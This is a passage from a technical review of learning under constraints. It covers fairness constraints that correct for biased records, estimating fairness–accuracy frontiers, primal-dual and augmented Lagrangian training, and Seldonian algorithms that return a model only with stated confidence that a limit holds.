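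Under equal opportunity, a learner that rejects all of group B must also reject all of group A, where the records are sound and half the applicants succeed. That would cause too many errors, even on the distorted records. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint, because the records omit successful people in group B at the same rate whether or not the classifier accepts them. It accepts two thirds of the successes in group A and two thirds of those that remain in group B.

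| Classifier | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on all 1,200 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 70.0% | 58.3% |
| With equal opportunity | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A developer who tests on the records would see a loss of 3.3 points where there is really a gain of 8.3.

Blum and Stangl prove that this works when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0,

where r is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best classifier, and β is the fraction of group B's successes that stay in the records. The expression compares what the learner would lose in group A by rejecting everyone with what it would seem to gain in group B. It is 0.11 in the example. A more general version also covers missing failures and successes that someone has mislabelled as failures. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier however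 severe these biases are, as long as some of group B's successes remain in the records with correct labels and some of its failures remain too.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The best classifier must accept the same fraction of both groups and make mistakes at the same rate in both, so that true success rates are equal. The bias must affect successful people at random, regardless of their other features, and the proof assumes unlimited data. Blum and Stangl say that equal success rates may not be realistic in all settings, but they cite evidence that arrest rates for some alleged crimes differ widely between groups that commit them at similar rates. Equalized odds, a stricter requirement that acceptance rates also be equal among those who would fail, works when successes are missing but not when they are mislabelled.

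The equal success rates can't be checked from the records alone. The 1,000 records in the example show a success rate of 50% in group A and 25% in group B, and they would look the same if nothing were missing and the groups really differed. In that case, the constraint would lower true accuracy by 3.3 points. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about how the records were produced.

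Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They explain this in terms of thresholds. In the example, every applicant has a p of either 2/3 or 1/3. The missing records lower these to 0.4 and 0.14 for group B but leave their order unchanged (own arithmetic). A threshold of 1/2 therefore rejects everyone in group B. The constraint lowers that threshold to between 0.14 and 0.4, which correctly separates the applicants whose p is 2/3 from those whose p is 1/3.

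If many people had probabilities in between, the threshold would have to be in exactly the right place. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to arbitrary distributions in two ways. The first lets the classifier decline to decide uncertain cases, and requires the best such classifier to already satisfy equal opportunity on the cases it decides. The second works for any class of models without abstaining, but requires the best model to satisfy equal opportunity on the true data and remain the best after small distortions of the probabilities. The records must also keep group B's successes and failures at nearly the same rate. Sharma and Deshpande caution that these simple models of bias cannot faithfully represent the historical and social biases in real data.

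It is less clear whether demographic parity can also recover the best classifier. Blum and Stangl argue that it fails, because the best classifier accepts different fractions of the two groups in the distorted records (a half and a third in their counterexample). Sharma and Deshpande state conditions under which it succeeds, and those conditions appear to hold in that counterexample (own check). It is hard to see how both can be right if acceptance rates are measured on the distorted records.

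Noisy features can also create a trade-off when every label is correct. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) considers features that separate future successes from failures less well in one group. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 1, half of each group would succeed, and the groups are equally large. Applicants who would succeed and those who would fail average 3 points apart in group A but only 2 in group B. The most accurate thresholds wrongly reject 6.7% of the applicants who would succeed in group A and 15.9% in group B. Making these rates equal raises the overall error from 11.3% to 11.9% (own arithmetic). If the test worked as well for group B as for group A, the trade-off would disappear and the overall error would fall to 6.7%.

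Dutta and colleagues therefore derive a condition under which collecting more features reduces the trade-off. They also prove that any fair classifier with less than the best accuracy on the given data is both fair and as accurate as possible on some ideal distribution. They conclude that developers should measure accuracy against ideal, unbiased data. The theorem gives this conclusion limited support, because such a distribution can exist without describing the actual population. An employer who has only the noisy test still has to make decisions with it, and still makes the extra mistakes. The case for collecting better features is stronger, because it doesn't depend on which distribution is ideal.

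### Estimating the frontier

In practice nobody knows the distribution, so an employer or auditor has to estimate the frontier from data. The method of Sharma and colleagues is close to the threshold example above. It needs only each person's group and probability of success (the "soft label"), not the features behind that probability. For a given λ, it estimates the thresholds from one part of the sample and the resulting error and acceptance rates from another. It then searches for the λ that gives the desired gap. Under smoothness assumptions, the estimates approach the true frontier as the sample grows.

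The difficulty is getting the probabilities. Sharma and colleagues also tried noisy probabilities from a logistic regression trained on yes-or-no labels in a standard census data set, and the estimated frontier still had lower error than every competing algorithm. A correct frontier should have lower error, but overconfident probabilities would produce the same result. A model that gives 0.95 where the true probability is 0.8 makes the unavoidable error look like 5% instead of 20%. Probabilities learned from distorted records would also distort the frontier.

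In American employment cases about disparate impact, the claimant has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, often without access to the employer's model or the means to train a similar one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how the frontier changes with the size of the model and the amount of training data. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to them, and extrapolates to the size of the contested model. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and how much data its developer used.

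The formula covers demographic parity and cross-entropy loss, a measure of error that penalises confidence in wrong answers. It gives an upper bound on the lowest attainable loss. If the contested model lies above the curve, a better model should exist, but a model on or below the curve may still not be the best available (own reasoning). The derivation assumes that the data come from a particular process and that the best models have a kind of symmetry. Cen and colleagues found that the formula still fitted when they broke these conditions, but they tested this only on synthetic data. A court would presumably want to see it predict the frontier of a large model on real applications before relying on it.

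Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, ask how close a developer with limited data can get to a chosen point on the frontier. They study a single linear model that must serve two groups, as in American lending, where people commonly read the law as forbidding a separate model for each group. They define fairness as a small difference between the groups' squared errors. The developer needs outcome data from both groups and must choose how much weight to give each group's error.

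The best shared model is a compromise between the lines that would fit each group separately, and the right compromise depends on how the features vary within each group. A lender may know this variation from its full pool of applicants, even if it has repayment data for only some of them. It should then fit a line for each group and use the known variation to combine them. Otherwise, it must also estimate the variation, and mistakes in that estimate lead to the wrong compromise, with a larger effect when the groups' lines differ more. In either case, estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so the balance between the groups' errors differs from the one the lender chose.

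This affects which data to collect. If the lender knows how much each group's features vary, Fallah and colleagues advise taking more observations from the group whose error has more weight and whose features vary more. If the lender doesn't know and the groups are very different, they advise sampling the groups about equally, even if the lender cares more about one of them. They also bound the estimation error along the whole frontier at once. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as much data from each group.

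## Learning under constraints from a finite sample

Calculating exactly how much a constraint reduces performance, as in the previous section, requires knowing the distribution of the data. A developer usually has only a sample, and has to estimate both the error and the constrained quantity from it.

Suppose the employer in the résumé example has records of 500 applicants from each group, and picks the line with the lowest squared error among those whose gap on these records is at most 0.1. A smaller gap means a higher error, so the chosen line has a gap of exactly 0.1 on the records. Its gap among future applicants differs from this by chance, typically by about 0.06. Because the optimisation leaves no margin for this sampling error, the true gap is above 0.1 in about half of all samples, and is about 0.2 or more in one sample in twenty (own arithmetic). With a hundred times as many records,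 the typical excess is a tenth as large, but the line still breaks the limit about half the time.

### What it means to learn under constraints

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extended a standard definition of learning to cover constraints. The developer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With enough data, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the method must return a model that is

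- near-optimal, with an error at most ε above V(e), the lowest error of any feasible model, and
- near-feasible, with every constrained quantity at most ε above its level.

A class of models is *probably approximately correct constrained* (PACC) learnable if some method achieves this for every ε, every δ and every distribution.

Near-feasible models may break the requirement slightly. A developer who can't accept that can train with the stricter level e − ε, which raises the error by about ε times the rate at which error increases as the level is lowered. In the résumé example, a safety margin of 0.06 adds about 0.05 to the squared error (own arithmetic). The next section explains how to choose a margin large enough for a stated confidence.

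Chamon and Ribeiro argued that constraints don't make learning fundamentally harder. If a class is learnable without constraints, a developer can learn under constraints by picking the best model that meets them on the sample, using about as much data as without them. But Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, give a counterexample to this selection rule. The learner chooses between two models with expected losses of 1/16 and 1/8. Both meet two requirements, but the better model only just meets them. On a sample, its result depends on the average of a random quantity whose true mean is zero. The better model fails one requirement if that average is positive and the other if it is negative, so the rule picks the worse model however large the sample is.

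Loosening each limit on the sample by the size of the sampling error fixes this, and the 2020 conclusion then appears to hold for constraints on averages (own reasoning). A practical obstacle is harder to remove, because gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, lowers a single quantity and doesn't keep others within limits. Even finding a network that meets the constraints on the sample can therefore be difficult.

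### The primal-dual method

The *primal-dual method* replaces the constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones. It uses the Lagrangian from earlier, with averages over the sample in place of true averages:

L = f(x) + λ(g(x) − e).

Training starts with λ at zero or some small value and repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers L.
2. Measure the violation, g(x) − e.
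3. Add the violation times a step size to λ. This raises λ if the model breaks the constraint and lowers it if there is slack. If λ would become negative, set it to zero.

With several constraints, each has its own multiplier. The table shows the method's steps on the résumé example with a permitted gap of 0.1, starting from the least-squares line (own arithmetic). The step size is 0.1 for the slope and 0.5 for the multiplier. The calculation uses true averages so that sampling error doesn't obscure the steps.

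| Update | Slope | Gap | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.723 | 0.553 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.417 | 0.669 |
| 8 | 0.948 | 0.103 | 0.864 |
| 9 | 0.952 | 0.096 | 0.862 |
| Limit | 0.950 | 0.100 | 0.850 |

In the first update, the slope s does not change, because least squares already minimises the error and λ is still zero. The violation is 0.567, so λ rises by half of that. In the second update, the derivative of L with respect to s is 6s − 4 − 2λ = −0.567, so s rises by 0.057. The gap shrinks with each further update until the ninth, when it falls below 0.1 and λ starts to decrease. Both s and λ then settle at the values calculated earlier, so the employer never had to guess that λ should be 0.85.

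In the version that Chamon and colleagues analyse, the developer trains the model almost to the minimum of L before each change to λ. That takes a lot of computation, so developers often alternate short steps, as in the table, or update the multipliers once per pass through the data. The convergence proofs don't cover these shortcuts, although Chamon and colleagues report good results with them.

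In one experiment, Chamon and colleagues trained a network to classify small images, with a limit on its loss on images that an attacker had altered. Without the limit, changes of only 1% of the pixel range cut accuracy from 85.4% to below 15%. With it, the multiplier climbed above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. It is hard to see how a developer would have arrived at that schedule with a fixed penalty. But training took two to five times as many passes through the data as standard training on altered images. A limit is also easier to choose than a penalty coefficient only if it applies to something people understand. Here the limits applied to a loss, but the researchers were aiming for particular accuracies, so they chose the limits by trial and error.

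### What bounds the error

For any fixed λ, the lowest value of L is a lower bound on the error of every model that meets the constraint on the sample. The primal-dual method searches for the λ that gives the highest such bound, D. The *empirical duality gap* is the difference between D, which a developer can in principle compute from the sample, and V(e), which depends on the unknown distribution. Chamon and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

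|V(e) − D| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

Here ζ is the sampling error, the largest difference between a sample average and the true average for any model in the class. It typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. For each constraint, the relevant sample size is the number of records the constraint concerns. If a constraint concerns a group that makes up 2% of 10,000 records, the developer has only 200 records to check it with.

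ν measures how far the class is from containing every blend of its models, and M converts that distance into loss. A richer class has a smaller ν but usually a larger ζ, because it has more ways to fit the noise in the sample.

Because Δ is the sum of the multipliers, a constraint with a larger multiplier λ is also harder to learn. Mismeasuring the constrained quantity by ζ has the same effect as moving the constraint level by ζ, which changes the lowest attainable error by about λζ. In the résumé example, mismeasuring the gap by 0.06 shifts the lowest attainable error by about 0.05 when the permitted gap is 0.1, but only by about 0.03 when it is 0.3 (own arithmetic). Chamon and colleagues therefore point out that a developer with little data has reason to loosen the requirements as well as to use a simpler model.

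If some model in the class meets every constraint by a margin of ξ, and losses lie between 0 and B, the multipliers add up to at most B/ξ. This bound is often loose. In the résumé example, its proof uses the line with slope 1, which has no gap and an error 0.333 above that of least squares. With a permitted gap of 0.1, this limits the multiplier to 0.333/0.1 ≈ 3.3, while its true value is 0.85 (own arithmetic).

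### Why richness helps, and what the theorems assume

The earlier example of minimising cos x with a limit of 0.5 on sin x shows how a poor class can leave a duality gap. The best lower bound is 0.5, at a multiplier of 1, while the lowest attainable value is 0.866, so the gap is 0.366 (own arithmetic). A random choice between the two ends would achieve 0.5 on average, but no single solution in the class does as well.

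If the losses are convex functions of the prediction, averaging the predictions of two models gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. A class that contains something close to every such average therefore has almost no duality gap. This can hold for a neural network even though its loss is not convex in its parameters. Chamon and Ribeiro's 2020 theorem for the primal-dual method relies on this argument, so it requires convex losses.

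Acceptance rates and error rates aren't convex, because a decision is either yes or no. For these, the 2021 theorem splices two models instead of averaging them, so that one handles some of the inputs and the other handles the rest. If no single input has positive probability, one can divide the inputs so that the spliced model reproduces any mixture of the two models' losses without choosing between them at random. An employer whose application form has only a few tick-boxes would violate this condition, since many applicants would have identical forms (own example). The theorem also requires a finite number of labels, and the set of blends must contain every splice. Non-convex regression needs a stronger continuity assumption.

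Both theorems also require a loss that does not jump when a prediction changes slightly. A count of acceptances does jump, so Chamon and colleagues replace it with a smooth S-shaped curve and add an assumption to justify doing so.

A small duality gap doesn't guarantee a good model. In the cosine example, the multiplier rises until it passes 1, when the solution jumps from one end of the range to the other, and then falls until the solution jumps back. This cycle repeats forever, so wherever the method is stopped, the solution either breaks the limit or has the worst value of the objective. Chamon and colleagues prove that picking at random among the models from all the updates is near-feasible and near-optimal on average. But a developer would have to store many models, and two identical applicants could get different decisions. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* also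 notes that such methods converge in value but can't guarantee a feasible outcome without this randomisation.

### The augmented Lagrangian

An older technique from optimisation deals with both the duality gap and the alternation. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, apply it to constrained learning. The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a squared term, so that whenever the constraint is broken or nearly binding, the developer minimises

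f(x) + λ(g(x) − e) + α(g(x) − e)².

When the model meets the requirement by a wide margin, the two added terms become constant, so widening the margin further has no benefit.

In the cosine example, take the correct multiplier of 0.577 and set α to 3. The sum is then 0.866 at the desired solution, 0.972 at x = 0 and 1.039 at x = π/2 (own arithmetic). The desired solution, which was the highest point of the ordinary Lagrangian, is the lowest point of the augmented one because the squared term adds enough curvature to outweigh the bulge in the frontier. This requires an α of at least about 2.3 here. In a real problem nobody knows the required value beforehand, so Boero and colleagues raise α periodically during training.

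They prove that the duality gap closes under fairly mild conditions. The objective must have a lower bound, the losses must vary continuously with the parameters, and the models that are nearly feasible and nearly optimal must form a closed and bounded set. But the gap may close only in the limit, as λ or α grows without bound. For finite values to suffice, the functions must be twice differentiable, the binding constraints must not duplicate each other near the optimum, and the Lagrangian must curve upwards in every direction that keeps those constraints binding. The curvature condition is the least likely to hold for large networks. It fails if the best models form a continuous family with equal performance, as they often do when a network has far more parameters than it needs (own reasoning).

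When the conditions hold, the term for the richness of the class disappears from the error bound, and a large enough sample brings the error as close as desired to that of the best feasible model in the class. The multipliers remain in the bound, so constraints with large multipliers are still harder to learn. The last model is also close to feasible and optimal, without averaging or random choice.

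Boero and colleagues tested this on records used to predict reoffending. The augmented method's last model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary method's last model and met the constraints better. The share of predictions that changed when they flipped a defendant's recorded gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. Choosing at random among the ordinary method's models worked about as well, so the main practical gain is that the developer can deploy one model.

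### Learning the value without a feasible model

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, show that the ordinary Lagrangian can also avoid the leftover error, at least in the optimal value. They study kernel classes, whose functions are typically weighted sums of bell-shaped curves, and let the learner use more complex functions as the sample grows. In the limit, these functions can approximate any splice. The estimate of V(e) therefore converges to the true value even for non-convex losses, and needs neither the curvature condition nor a tuned α.

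Feasibility is harder to guarantee. At the best multiplier, several models may tie for the lowest value of L, and the theory only ensures that some average of their constrained quantities meets the limit, though possibly no single model does. Rahimi and colleagues define the closure-realization gap, which measures how far the class is from containing a model that matches this average. If the gap is zero, the learner's models become feasible and optimal as the sample grows. The gap is zero, for example, when the best prediction is unique for almost every input. If the gap is positive, a violation of up to that size can remain however much data there is. They construct a problem with a gap of 1/4 in which a learner that picks the wrong one of two tied models breaks the limit by exactly 1/4.

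Their feasibility results also assume that the models learned from samples approach the best models for the true distribution. Their general test for this assumption applies only when the best prediction is unique, so it doesn't cover the tied cases where the gap matters. They verify the assumption by hand for their constructed problem and call finding a broader test the main open problem.

They also use a weaker definition of "learnable", in which the sample size needed may depend on the distribution. They prove that for such flexible classes no single sample size works for all distributions, even without constraints. They argue that the earlier guarantees also depend on the distribution, because the room to spare, ξ, does. A developer therefore can't tell from these theorems how many records are enough. Under a further assumption about how well simple functions approximate the best ones,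 the number needed to estimate V(e) within ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as much data.

### When a requirement proves too expensive

All these guarantees assume that a feasible model exists. If none does, the ordinary primal-dual method keeps raising the multiplier, and the primary objective counts for less and less. Even when the requirement is achievable, whoever set it may not have known how it would affect performance. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits the error at each step of a forecast, and the effect of each limit depends on the model, the data and the training method in ways that are hard to predict.

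*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) lets the training method adjust the constraint levels. The developer sets a level e and a penalty h(u) for relaxing it by u, and the method minimises f(x) + h(u) subject to g(x) ≤ e + u. It relaxes the level until the marginal penalty equals the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, λ. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows that with the quadratic penalty βu²/2, the relaxation is λ/β. Constraints with larger multipliers are therefore relaxed more, and those with a multiplier of zero are not relaxed.

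In the résumé example with a stated level of 0.1 and β = 7, the price at a gap of 0.1 + u is 0.85 − 1.5u. This equals 7u when u is 0.1, so the method gives a gap of 0.2. The table compares this result with those from holding the level or the coefficient fixed, and shows the effect of doubling the noise variance of the résumé scores (own calculations).

| What the employer fixes | Gap, original noise | Squared error | Gap, doubled noise | Squared error |
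|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 1.81 |
| Coefficient of 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.575 | 1.18 |
| Level of 0.1, relaxed with β = 7 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 1.49 |

When the scores get noisier, resilient learning allows some increase in both the gap and the error. Hounie and colleagues tested the approach on image classification, where certain changes to an image were required not to affect the prediction, and on training across several data holders whose data differ. Such requirements are often guesses about what would help, so it makes sense to relax one that turns out to reduce performance a lot.

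For a limit that protects people, however, feasibility often takes priority over performance, as Chamon and Ribeiro put it. Resilient learning can also relax the wrong limits, because it relaxes a limit more when doing so improves performance more, and that improvement doesn't measure the harm a looser limit would do. If a policy for insulin doses could keep average blood sugar much closer to its best level by allowing more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, the method would relax that safety limit more than others with the same β.

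The developer can make β larger for serious harms, but that means choosing a coefficient again. With the quadratic cost, resilient learning is equivalent to adding β/2 times the squared violation to the primary objective (own reasoning). The objection that Ramirez and colleagues raise against penalties for hard requirements therefore applies here too, except that resilient learning records the stated level and the amount of relaxation. For a non-negotiable limit, it is safer to use the method as a diagnostic. The relaxation shows how far the requirement is from what the data and the model allow, and the people responsible can then look for better data, change the limit openly or decide not to deploy the system.

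## Requiring confidence that the constraint holds

The guarantees in the previous section hold once the sample is large enough, but a developer can't tell from them whether a particular sample is large enough. Thomas and colleagues address this with a method that lets the user limit how often it may return a model that breaks the constraint. If the data can't support that level of confidence, the method returns no model.

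### The Seldonian problem

Thomas and colleagues state the task as a search over learning algorithms. The designer looks for the algorithm a that

maximises f(a), subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for each constraint.

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, and f(a) measures how well the algorithm performs. The function g is the amount by which a model's constrained quantity exceeds its permitted level, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of returning a model that breaks the constraint. For the résumé example with a permitted gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, g is the size of the gap minus 0.1, and δ is 0.05. An algorithm that satisfies every such condition is called a *Seldonian algorithm*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

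With standard methods, the user has to work out which models are acceptable or find a suitable penalty coefficient. With a Seldonian algorithm, the employer only has to specify what to measure, how much of it is acceptable and how confident to be that the limit is met. The designer, who may never see the employer's data, has to make sure the algorithm meets these requirements. Thomas and colleagues regard moving this work from the user to the designer as the main point of the framework, since many people who apply machine learning are experts in medicine or hiring but not in statistics.

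*Advanced Topics*, a tutorial from UMass Amherst, where several of the framework's designers worked, describes an interface by Stephen Giguere that makes this practical. The user types a formula, such as the absolute difference between the squared errors for men and for women, minus 1. The software computes a confidence interval for each error and uses both to calculate an interval for the whole formula. For example, using our own figures, if the intervals are 1.4 to 1.8 for men and 1.1 to 1.3 for women, the difference is between 0.1 and 0.7, so the formula is at most −0.3 and the model passes.

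Bounding the two groups' mean errors separately is convenient but requires more data. In the résumé example, it makes the margin about 60% wider than bounding their difference directly, so the same precision requires about 2.6 times as many cases (own arithmetic).

### What the probability refers to

The probability δ refers to the random draw of the training data. Once the algorithm has returned a line, that line's true gap is fixed, and it either exceeds 0.1 or doesn't. If 1,000 employers each collected their own sample from the same population and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05, at most about 50 of them should get a line whose true gap exceeds 0.1.

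A requirement can also involve a second probability, over individual decisions. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier whose probability of calling a malignant tumour benign must not exceed 0.1%. The 0.1% is part of the constraint, while δ limits the probability that training produces a classifier that misses malignant tumours at a higher rate.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because a run that returns no model counts as a success. Suppose 90 of 100 runs produce a bad candidate and 10 produce a good one. If the check passes 5% of the bad candidates and 80% of the good ones, it returns 4.5 bad models and 8 good ones on average. Fewer than 5% of all runs then return a bad model, but 36% of the returned models are bad (own arithmetic). The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that 95% of returned models are acceptable, because that share also depends on how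 often the candidates are good.

When a method has several constraints, each has its own δ. With four constraints at 5% each, the probability that the returned model breaks at least one could be as high as 20%. A user who wants 95% confidence that all four hold has to combine them into one constraint or divide the 5% among them.

### The standard algorithm

Any algorithm that satisfies the condition is Seldonian. The usual design, which UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* sets out for beginners, has four steps:

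1. Split the data at random into candidate data and safety data. For the résumé example, Thomas and colleagues used 20% for the first and 80% for the second.
2. Using only the candidate data, find the model with the best performance among those predicted to pass the safety test. This model is the *candidate solution*.
3. Run the *safety test*. On the safety data, compute an upper bound on g for the candidate that holds with probability 1 − δ.
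4. If the bound is at most zero, return the candidate. Otherwise return *No Solution Found*.

The split is essential. Suppose a developer computed a 95% bound for each of many models on the same data and kept the best model that passed. Each bound would be wrong at most 5% of the time, but the developer would tend to pick a model whose gap the sample happened to understate. Thomas and colleagues point out that the probability of ending up with an unacceptable model could then be as high as δ times the number of models considered, up to 100%. With separate safety data, the candidate is fixed before the test, so a single bound is enough and the guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer found the candidate. A poor search only makes No Solution Found more likely or the returned model less accurate.

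For the upper bound, the tutorial uses Student's t distribution, a standard tool for estimating an average from a sample. If the safety data give m independent estimates of g, with mean ĝ and standard deviation s, the bound is

ĝ + t·s/√m,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For a one-sided 95% bound on a large sample, t is about 1.645. A gap can be too large in either direction, so the résumé example needs two one-sided tests with a δ of 0.025 each, which raises t to about 1.96.

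This bound assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is only approximately true for most data. Thomas and colleagues therefore call algorithms that use it *quasi-Seldonian*. Their strictly Seldonian version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range b for the individual estimates and gives the bound

ĝ + b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The Hoeffding margin is much looser than the Student t margin because it has to hold for every distribution within the range. If each prediction error in the résumé example lies between −3 and 3, the difference between two errors has a range of 12. The Hoeffding margin is then about six times the t margin, and matching the t margin takes about 35 times as many cases (own arithmetic). Thomas and colleagues found a similar, thirtyfold difference in sample size between their two algorithms.

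In step 2, the developer predicts the outcome of the safety test by computing the same bound on the candidate data, using the size of the safety data in the formula. The tutorial then doubles the margin, because the search otherwise overfits the candidate data and picks models that fail the safety test. The tutorial calls this a hack, but it makes passing more likely. Without doubling, the search settles on a model that only just passes on the candidate data, and such a model passes the safety test about half the time. Doubling raises that to about 80% in the résumé example, with a 20/80 split and a large sample (own rough arithmetic).

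### What confidence costs

In the résumé example, suppose that the n held-out cases are split evenly between the two groups and that the error variance is about 1 within each group. By these formulas, the estimated gap has a standard error of 2/√n (own arithmetic, here and in the rest of this subsection). The safety test adds a margin of 1.96 standard errors, or 3.92/√n, to the estimated gap. With 1,000 held-out cases the margin is 0.124, so even a line with an estimated gap of zero fails, because the data can't rule out a true gap above 0.1.

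With the doubled margin, candidate selection looks for a line whose gap is at most 0.1 − 7.84/√n. The frontier formula, 1 − e + 0.75e², gives the error of the best such line.

| Held-out cases | Margin in the safety test | Gap the candidate must aim for | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.124 | impossible | No Solution Found |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.979 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.075 | 0.929 |
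| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.092 | 0.914 |
| Distribution fully known | 0 | 0.100 | 0.908 |

With 10,000 held-out cases, the constraint raises the error from 0.667 to 0.908, and requiring confidence that it holds adds another 0.071. As with the safety margin in the previous section, the second increase is roughly the rate at which the error rises as the constraint tightens, multiplied by the doubled margin. This increase shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and below about 6,150 held-out cases no line qualifies as a candidate.

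(In the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues ran on this example, the predicted margin is only about 1.4 times the one in the test. The prediction formula counts all held-out applicants, while the test counts pairs with one applicant from each group.)

Pairing also wastes data when the groups are unbalanced. If group B supplies only 10% of 10,000 held-out applicants, the algorithm can form 1,000 pairs, which leaves 8,000 applicants unused. The doubled margin is then 0.175, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found, although 10,000 applicants split evenly between the groups would have been enough. Using all the applicants from group A would reduce the doubled margin to 0.131, which is still too large, so the employer needs more applicants from group B.

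### Where the guarantee can fail

The normal approximation is reasonable for an average of many similar prediction errors, but it can fail badly for rare harms. Suppose the tumour classifier, whose limit is 0.1%, actually misses 0.2% of malignant tumours. In 37% of samples of 500 malignant tumours, it misses none. The sample mean and standard deviation of the misses are then both zero, so the Student t bound on the miss rate is also zero and the classifier passes. A classifier with twice the permitted miss rate therefore passes 37% of the time, when it should pass at most 5% of the time (own arithmetic).

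Hoeffding's inequality doesn't have this problem, but approving even a perfect classifier with it would require about 1.5 million malignant tumours. An exact bound for yes-or-no outcomes is a better choice, because it would require only about 3,000 tumours without a miss (own arithmetic). The choice of bound therefore matters as much as the choice of δ. Thomas and colleagues ask designers of quasi-Seldonian algorithms to state the assumptions behind them, and note that medical research relies on the same approximations.

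Developers can also undermine the guarantee by rerunning the algorithm until a model passes. If a candidate fails and the developer adjusts the model and tests it again on the same safety data, those data influence which model is returned. *Advanced Topics* therefore requires entirely new safety data after each No Solution Found. Even with new data, the risk grows with each run. Thomas and colleagues put the probability of returning at least one bad model in k runs at up to kδ, which is 50% for ten runs when δ is 5%.

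A developer who plans ten attempts in advance could instead allow a 0.5% risk for each. If the developer learns only whether each candidate passed and stops at the first pass, all ten can use the same safety data, because the total risk stays below 5% (own reasoning). In the résumé example, this takes about twice as many held-out cases as a single test. The main difficulty is organisational, because an outsider who sees a passing model can't tell how many candidates failed before it.

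A change in the population after training is harder to control, because the bound applies only to the population the safety data came from. Suppose a line has a gap of 0.02 among applicants with a degree and 0.2 among those without, and groups A and B have the same share of graduates. If 80% of applicants have degrees, the overall gap is 0.056 and the line is acceptable. If the employer starts recruiting elsewhere and only 40% have degrees, the gap becomes 0.128 (own arithmetic).

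*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere et al., 2022) presents Shifty, a family of algorithms for this situation. Giguere and colleagues assume that only the shares of different kinds of people change, and that the relation between features and outcomes within each kind stays the same. The algorithms need no data from the new population and cover both known and unknown shifts. In the example, an employer who expects between 40% and 80% of future applicants to have degrees could test the line at 40% and at 80%, because the gap changes at a constant rate between them (own reasoning). In Giguere and colleagues' tests on census records and university entrance exams, Shifty's models stayed fair after such shifts, while models from existing methods did not.

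*[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, 2023), a reproduction of the study, summarises its claim as fairness without a loss in performance, given enough training data. That can be true of particular data sets but not in general, because a limit that must hold for a whole range of populations is at least as strict as one for the original population alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover other kinds of change, such as résumé scores becoming noisier because applicants have started using the same writing software.

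According to UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, researchers have also produced machine-checked proofs of the guarantees, and versions for environments that change over time and for training data that someone has corrupted. Each version needs its own assumption about what can go wrong.

No version protects against a harm that nobody specified, and Thomas and colleagues say explicitly that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. A constraint can also omit relevant distinctions. For example, a limit on the average time a patient spends with low blood sugar counts a mild hour and a dangerous hour equally, unless the definition gives the dangerous hour more weight. The user needs to recognise harm in the records, but doesn't need to know which policies cause it.

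### When there is no solution

An algorithm that always returns No Solution Found never breaks a constraint, so it is trivially Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues rely on the primary objective to rule it out, since an algorithm that never returns a model is useless. They also say that returning No Solution Found makes most sense when the user can keep using an existing system. The framework may not be suitable when someone has to make a decision and has no acceptable fallback.

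The fallback used when a new model fails the safety test may itself be unsafe. In the first section's example, the employer's current line has a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 1. With 1,000 held-out cases, a new line with an estimated gap of zero fails the test, so the employer keeps the current line, even though the new line's true gap is almost certainly below 0.2 (own arithmetic). Keeping the current line counts as safe only because the problem is defined that way.

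One remedy is to define the constraint relative to the current system. *Advanced Topics* describes a version in which the user labels outcomes as undesirable or not, and the algorithm has at most a probability δ of returning a model that makes undesirable outcomes more common than they are now. The insulin study from the first section used a constraint of this kind. In the hiring case, the employer could require a gap no larger than the current one, and 1,000 cases would easily be enough to show that the new line meets this requirement. The drawback is that if the current system is bad, its replacement only has to be no worse. A sensible approach is to use the relative constraint to decide whether to switch, and to report separately whether the data support the 0.1 limit.

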